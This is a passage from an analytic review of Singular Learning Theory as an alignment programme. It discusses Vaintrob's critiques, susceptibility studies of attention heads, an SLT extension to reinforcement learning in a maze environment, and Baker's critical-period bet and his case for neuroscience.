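Vaintrob came to doubt that the theory describes what gradient descent learns. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the formula is correct for any fixed network once n is large enough. But n may need to be exponentially large in the number of parameters, and real networks have an enormous number of them.

He also points out that the singularity has to be exact. For example, the excess loss a²b² has λ = 1/2. Adding a tiny term, 10⁻⁶(a² + b²), gives the loss a single best point with ordinary curvature in every direction, so λ becomes 1, the regular value. The original singularity still describes the model well while n is far below a million, but the theorem about the limit no longer applies to it. Real networks have many small imperfections like this one.

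Vaintrob grants that these are worst cases and that approximations often work better in practice than the mathematics can guarantee, so he gives two examples where he thinks SLT fails. One is modular addition again, but with a squared-error loss. Mean field theory, a method from physics, predicts how a Bayesian learner behaves on this task, and experiments agree with it. Each neuron's weights behave as if they were drawn at random from a common distribution. The leading term of the free energy comes from this distribution rather than from any single singularity.

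The other example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, a common way to adapt large models with fewer resources. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. SLT is correct if some of these values are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that most singular values in real networks follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th value is 16 per cent of the first and the 101st is only 0.4 per cent smaller than the 100th, so there is no clear cutoff below which values can be treated as zero. Vaintrob compared SLT's prediction with the exact formula and found that even the predicted rate of growth is wrong.

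This is a serious objection to using the free energy formula to predict what a large network learns, as Baker wants to. Vaintrob still thinks λ̂ and related measurements reveal interesting things about learning, though he wants researchers to stop treating them as confirmation of SLT. One of his examples is a result by Baker.

### Language models

That result concerns how a network depends on its data. Readers of Baker's dialogue with kave came to agree that singularity is a property of the map from parameters to functions. But λ also depends on the data, so one can ask how it would change if the data changed slightly.

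Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure such responses in parts of a language model. They take one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text, and consider the excess loss φ when only that head's weights vary. They then ask how the average of φ would change if the data shifted slightly, for instance towards computer code. If ΔL is the difference the shift makes to the loss, the head's susceptibility is

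χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

with the covariance taken over the parameter settings that the sampler visits. Nobody has to retrain the network.

They also calculate χ for single tokens, the word fragments a model reads and predicts. After subtracting each head's average, they interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token, because changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head hinders prediction of the token.

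Their network has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. One pattern, common to all the heads, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in susceptibility in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It mainly reflects where words begin and end. The next pattern accounts for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separates the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. If B followed A earlier in the text, this circuit predicts B the next time A appears. The separation appeared in all four training runs they examined. A third pattern corresponds less clearly to heads that help match brackets.

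Earlier researchers had found the induction circuit in this network by switching off attention heads. The method also found it, which is good evidence that the method detects real structure, but it describes a network after training. Baker and colleagues say that their main limitation is the quality of the sampling, and that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

Vaintrob calls the result elegant but not properly a result of SLT, and the mathematics supports him. The covariance formula follows from differentiating an average over the posterior. It holds for any sample size, whether or not the model is singular, so the experiment doesn't test the free energy formula. The experiment also doesn't test whether SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling, because the sampler starts from a network SGD has already trained and stays close to it.

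The sampler's temperature is also far from the limit that SLT describes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which applies the same method throughout training, uses nβ = 30. Watanabe's formula sets β = 1/log n, which gives nβ = 30 at only about 150 samples.

*Embryology of a Language Model* builds on five stages of training that Hoogland and colleagues had identified in the same kind of network. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns and patterns with gaps. It then develops heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues could tell that the network was changing in the fifth stage, but not what it was mainly learning.

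In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) still presents SLT as a way to understand and predict how AI systems generalise, by relating the data to structures inside the model. Andrew Gordon, Baker and colleagues work on that relation in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) by defining patterns in the data without reference to any network, using a matrix that relates contexts to the tokens that follow them. Sequences that share the strongest patterns should then have similar susceptibilities. This could let researchers predict from the data which tokens a network will treat alike, although they would still have to work out the algorithm responsible.

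Researchers have also begun to use these ideas on much larger models, as in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Larger models alone won't make the theory predictive, because someone would still have to say before a training run which circuit will form, or when. kave and Baker discuss a test of this kind, in which researchers would use λ̂ to predict when a network's critical period will end.

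## Does it extend to reinforcement learning, values and brains?

Nearly all the experiments above use supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers. For Baker's plan to work, the theory must also cover brains and reinforcement learning agents, which act, receive rewards and change to get more of them. Baker thinks the brain is closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised learning, so he needs to extend the theory to reinforcement learning before he can attempt to extend it to the brain.

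### The argument from shared success

Baker argues in *My hopes for alignment* that the same kinds of network succeed at supervised and reinforcement learning, and improve with scale in similar ways, so it would be strange if they succeeded for very different reasons. SLT gives an account of supervised learning, so it or something like it should also account for reinforcement learning. In the dialogue with kave, he also predicts that an agent should start near singularities with a low λ and later move to ones with a higher λ and better performance.

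He then extends the argument to brains, with a little less confidence. Many of the best network architectures were inspired by the brain, which also makes small changes to itself after a reward. He thinks the brain is almost certainly singular, because many different brain states would produce the same behaviour.

kave asks how likely SLT is to explain the brain usefully, given that it usefully explains neural networks. Baker says 80 to 95 per cent. He suggests asking again in six months, because people who are excited about a pet theory like to apply it to everything, though he says he is already adjusting for that. kave finds the number hard to square with the need for a loop in which theory improves brain emulation and emulation improves the theory. Baker agrees that this loop looks unlikely to work. His number mostly covers something easier. Neural networks are already good at predicting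 brain data, so a theory that makes new predictions about networks should make at least some about brains. How much it helps depends on the loop. The estimate is also conditional: someone who gave even odds that SLT explains networks would put the chance of both below one half.

The argument is weakest where it infers a shared cause from shared success. Murfet conceded to Skalse that SLT does not yet explain why networks do well on natural data, so there is no complete explanation to extend to other systems. Singularity alone can't explain this success, because a network that learns nothing useful is as singular as one that masters its task. The standard theory also assumes that samples come from one fixed distribution, but an agent's behaviour affects what it sees next, as when a robot that learns to open doors starts to see new rooms.

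In its favour, SLT assumes little about the learner. Baker contrasts it with the neural tangent kernel, another mathematical theory of deep learning. As kave puts it, that theory idealises a neural network, while SLT idealises a learning system. This generality is a good reason to expect that someone could restate the theorems for agents. It helps less with brains, because Baker says researchers would first have to know what updates the brain, which of its parts correspond to parameters, and whether analytic functions approximate what it computes.

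### Baker's work on agents

Baker moved to reinforcement learning in 2024. In *What and Why*, he calls it a likely path to AIs that act as agents, and says that the usual arguments for AI risk have fewer ways to fail when rewards depend mostly on outcomes. SLT is much less prominent there than in his 2023 posts. He lists it last among three reasons for studying how networks develop, and he planned to draw on other theories too, such as computational mechanics.

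Baker began with a maze environment that earlier researchers had used to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The agent's reward rose in one sudden jump, and the accompanying changes in its algorithm were too subtle to suggest hypotheses. The code was complicated and training was slow, so he couldn't check whether different runs behaved alike. He largely finished the analysis but found the results too simple for the conference paper he had promised.

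He then switched to Craftax, a survival game that rewards an agent for unlocking achievements. One achievement is placing a plant, and only the first plant earns a reward. After an agent discovered this reward, it placed many plants in later episodes, then gradually cut back to one. Baker consistently found that the range of situations in which an agent performs an action grows enormously after the first reward, then shrinks as the agent learns what led to the reward.

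This finding is interesting for a theory of how values form, but it is not evidence for SLT. The change could be a move from a simple policy to a complex one, since an agent that plants only once has to keep track of what it has done, but Baker gives no estimate of λ for these agents. A plainer explanation is that an agent that has just found a reward can't yet tell which features of the situation mattered.

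### A free energy formula for agents

The mathematical extension came from other researchers, most of them at Timaeus, an organisation that applies SLT to alignment. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with the regret G(w), the difference between the best achievable average return and the average return of the policy with parameters w. To turn regret into a posterior, they use a rule from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost).

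Each data point is a trajectory τ, the record of one whole episode. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced these trajectories, so Elliott and colleagues reweight them to estimate the regret of a policy w:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] · g(τ_i)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under policy w, w_i is the policy that produced τ_i, and g is the best expected return from the starting point minus the return the trajectory earned. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the calculation needs only the probabilities of the agent's actions. The free energy of a region around a local minimum of the regret is then

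F = nG_n + λ log n

plus terms that grow more slowly than log n. This is Watanabe's formula with regret in place of loss, and λ now describes the geometry of the regret.

The theorem removes part of the difficulty about a fixed distribution, because the trajectories can come from different policies. It still assumes the trajectories are independent, but in real training each new policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes.

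A more restrictive assumption is that no possible trajectory has a return higher than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if every action has only one possible result and the model contains an optimal policy, but it can fail when results are random. Suppose the best available action gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best expected return is 1, so a trajectory with a return of 2 has a regret of −1, and the theorem does not apply. Elliott and colleagues say that extending the result much further will require new techniques.

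Baker had anticipated a weaker form of one of the theorem's conditions in a footnote to *My hopes for alignment*. He expected the reward landscape to be "pretty insane", but he noted that the probability of any sequence of actions changes smoothly with the weights, so the expected reward does too. The theorem needs the stronger condition that the policy is an analytic function of the parameters.

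Elliott and colleagues tested the resulting picture in a simplified version of the kind of environment that had frustrated Baker. A mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a larger reward for arriving sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages:

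| Stage | What the agent does | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These figures come from 25 independently trained agents. Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ̂ rose, as Baker had predicted to kave. This is the best evidence so far for his extending the theory from supervised to reinforcement learning.

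The evidence has limits. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions, and with some other settings the agents skipped the second stage. They predicted the time of the first transition quite accurately, but they did so by fitting a straight line to the training settings, without using λ. They also leave open how concentration of the posterior relates to SGD, which is unresolved in supervised learning too.

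As in supervised learning, a Bayesian learner can favour a simpler but worse policy until n / log n reaches Δλ/ΔG, where n is the number of episodes. Between the second and third stages, Δλ is about 203 on the measured averages. If the difference in regret, ΔG, were 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the learner would favour the second stage for about the first 20,000 episodes. This matters for alignment because someone who stopped training during that time would have an agent that seeks the corner when its designer wanted one that seeks cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a learner could favour acquiring resources in the same way, if that is simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task, but they did not test this.

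The second and third stages differ in what the agent pursues, so this experiment comes closer to studying values than the supervised ones do. The researchers identified the agent's goals by comparing each policy with descriptions they had written in advance, not from λ̂. In the third stage, λ̂ also drifted down while behaviour hardly changed, so a change in λ̂ need not mean a change in goals. Baker would still need a way to identify the goal from the network and describe its form.

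### Critical periods

Baker's first experiment, in late 2023, was about critical periods, early stages of learning when poor input does lasting damage. Both brains and networks seem to have them. A kitten that has one eye covered from birth for too long suffers lasting damage to its sight. Achille, Rovere and Soatto found a similar effect in networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs (*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, 2017). They blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. Then they trained for 160 more epochs, or passes through the data, on sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it.

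Baker's explanation adds an inverse temperature β to the free energy formula:

F = nβL + λ log n

He supposes that β rises with each epoch, so that training gradually cools. Blurred and sharp images suit different phases. At high temperature, SGD moves easily between the phases. As training cools, SGD gets stuck, and if it has seen only blurred images by then, it stays in the wrong phase for sharp ones. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which should raise the temperature and make the critical period end later.

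Much of this argument does not depend on SLT. The free energies show which phase the posterior favours, but how hard it is to cross between phases depends on the region between them. kave raised this distinction, and Baker agreed that the crossing matters more in the short run. His prediction about batch size therefore tests whether noise in SGD acts like temperature, which someone could believe without accepting SLT's claims about λ.

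kave and Baker bet $10 at even odds on whether a batch size of 64 would make the critical period end later than a batch size of 128. Baker bet against his own theory. Common sense told him that smaller batches mean more steps in each epoch, so everything should happen sooner. kave took the theory's side and won. With a batch size of 128, the curve of final accuracy had a kink when the blur ended between epochs 80 and 100. With 64, the kink came between epochs 120 and 160. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this is a move from roughly 31,000–39,000 steps to 94,000–125,000. If the number of steps were what mattered, the kink would have moved to between epochs 40 and 50.

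Baker bet on the other side, which makes this a fairer test than most. But he shows only one curve for each batch size, and he and kave located the kinks by eye. An early plot with a batch size of 64 showed little sign of a transition apart from a sharp drop at epoch 400. Baker discarded a later plot because he had accidentally changed the training settings, and went back to the old code for the plot that settled the bet. He also tried a batch size of 256, which should have moved the kink earlier, but he could say only that it had not moved later.

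The evidence about λ is weaker. In the abstract, Baker says that λ rose only during the critical epochs and counts this as support for the theory, but in the body of the post he calls λ̂ "only loosely informative" about where the critical point was. He had at first expected λ to fall over the epochs, until he found an error in his mathematics that reversed the prediction. His plot of λ̂ in normal training came from too short a run and had numerical problems, so he had no good control and can't tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway. He also worries that accuracy falls smoothly as the blur lasts longer, which suggests many phases rather than the two in his argument.

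The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, could also explain the batch-size result. Achille and colleagues reduced it exponentially during training. Baker does not give his schedule, but a replication of their work would probably do the same. A common approximation makes the temperature of SGD proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reduces the learning rate by 3 per cent per epoch, which halves it about every 23 epochs. On that schedule, halving the batch size would delay any given temperature by about 23 epochs. Baker's readings are consistent with a delay of 20 to 80 epochs, so the schedule could cause the cooling that he attributes to the epochs themselves.

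Pawlak also found that resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ends almost closes the gap in accuracy. This fits the idea that a hotter network can escape, though a higher learning rate also makes every step larger. The learning-rate schedule doesn't fully explain the critical period, because Achille and colleagues still found one with a constant learning rate, on a longer time scale.

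Temperature also doesn't explain why only some kinds of bad data do lasting damage. Achille and colleagues found that networks recover fully from upside-down images or shuffled labels, and that pure noise harms them less than blur. They also found more damage in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge* (2023) offers a rival mathematical model in which critical periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Baker could add these factors to his explanation, since both affect λ, but he would have to show that they change how hard it is to cross between phases.

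### Looking for values in the brain

By 2024 Baker was also arguing for neuroscience without relying on SLT. In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, he compares studying human values with two other strategies, corrigibility and control. He thinks corrigibility requires a lot of philosophical work and its solutions may be hard to implement in deep learning, while control requires understanding the behaviour of inherently unpredictable systems. The brain, however, is a working example of what he wants, and researchers can test their ideas about it. He expects the findings to transfer to artificial networks because they rest on the same fundamental principles as biological ones.

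A commenter asks whether anyone knows this. Baker clarifies with a milder claim, that he would not be surprised if the brain relies on the same things that make neural networks work. This repeats the argument from shared success and has the same weakness.

Another commenter objects that someone has to do conceptual work before looking for values in a brain. Values might be represented so cleanly that a researcher could find them by examining the brain's parts, or they might be separable from everything else only after someone has decided what counts as a value. The commenter expects the second, and thinks this problem may be most of what makes alignment difficult. Baker replies that neuroscientists can work from the top down, starting with a theory of what they are looking for. The commenter answers that this amounts to solving the conceptual problem directly, and that doing so may be easier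 in AI systems, which researchers can manipulate more freely. Baker agrees, and says this is why he works on AI systems.

With that concession, he gives up the claim that neuroscience needs little philosophy, but a narrower disagreement remains. The commenter would find the parts of an AI that behave like values and steer them with human preferences, without requiring the method to work on brains. Baker thinks this is fine if alignment is easy, but that if it is hard, the AI may have no values close to human ones, and steering would not produce them. He therefore wants a definition of values that covers both AI systems and brains. His reason is good, but such a definition is still hard to find.

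The other main objection is the puddle comparison, which casts doubt on whether human values would survive in a much larger brain. Baker treats this as a technical question about what determines a person's values. SLT would help somewhat with this question, because λ depends on both the architecture and the data. But that dependence also supports the objection. Two learners can both follow the free energy formula and still acquire different values, since what is simple for a human brain may be complex for a larger brain or a transformer.
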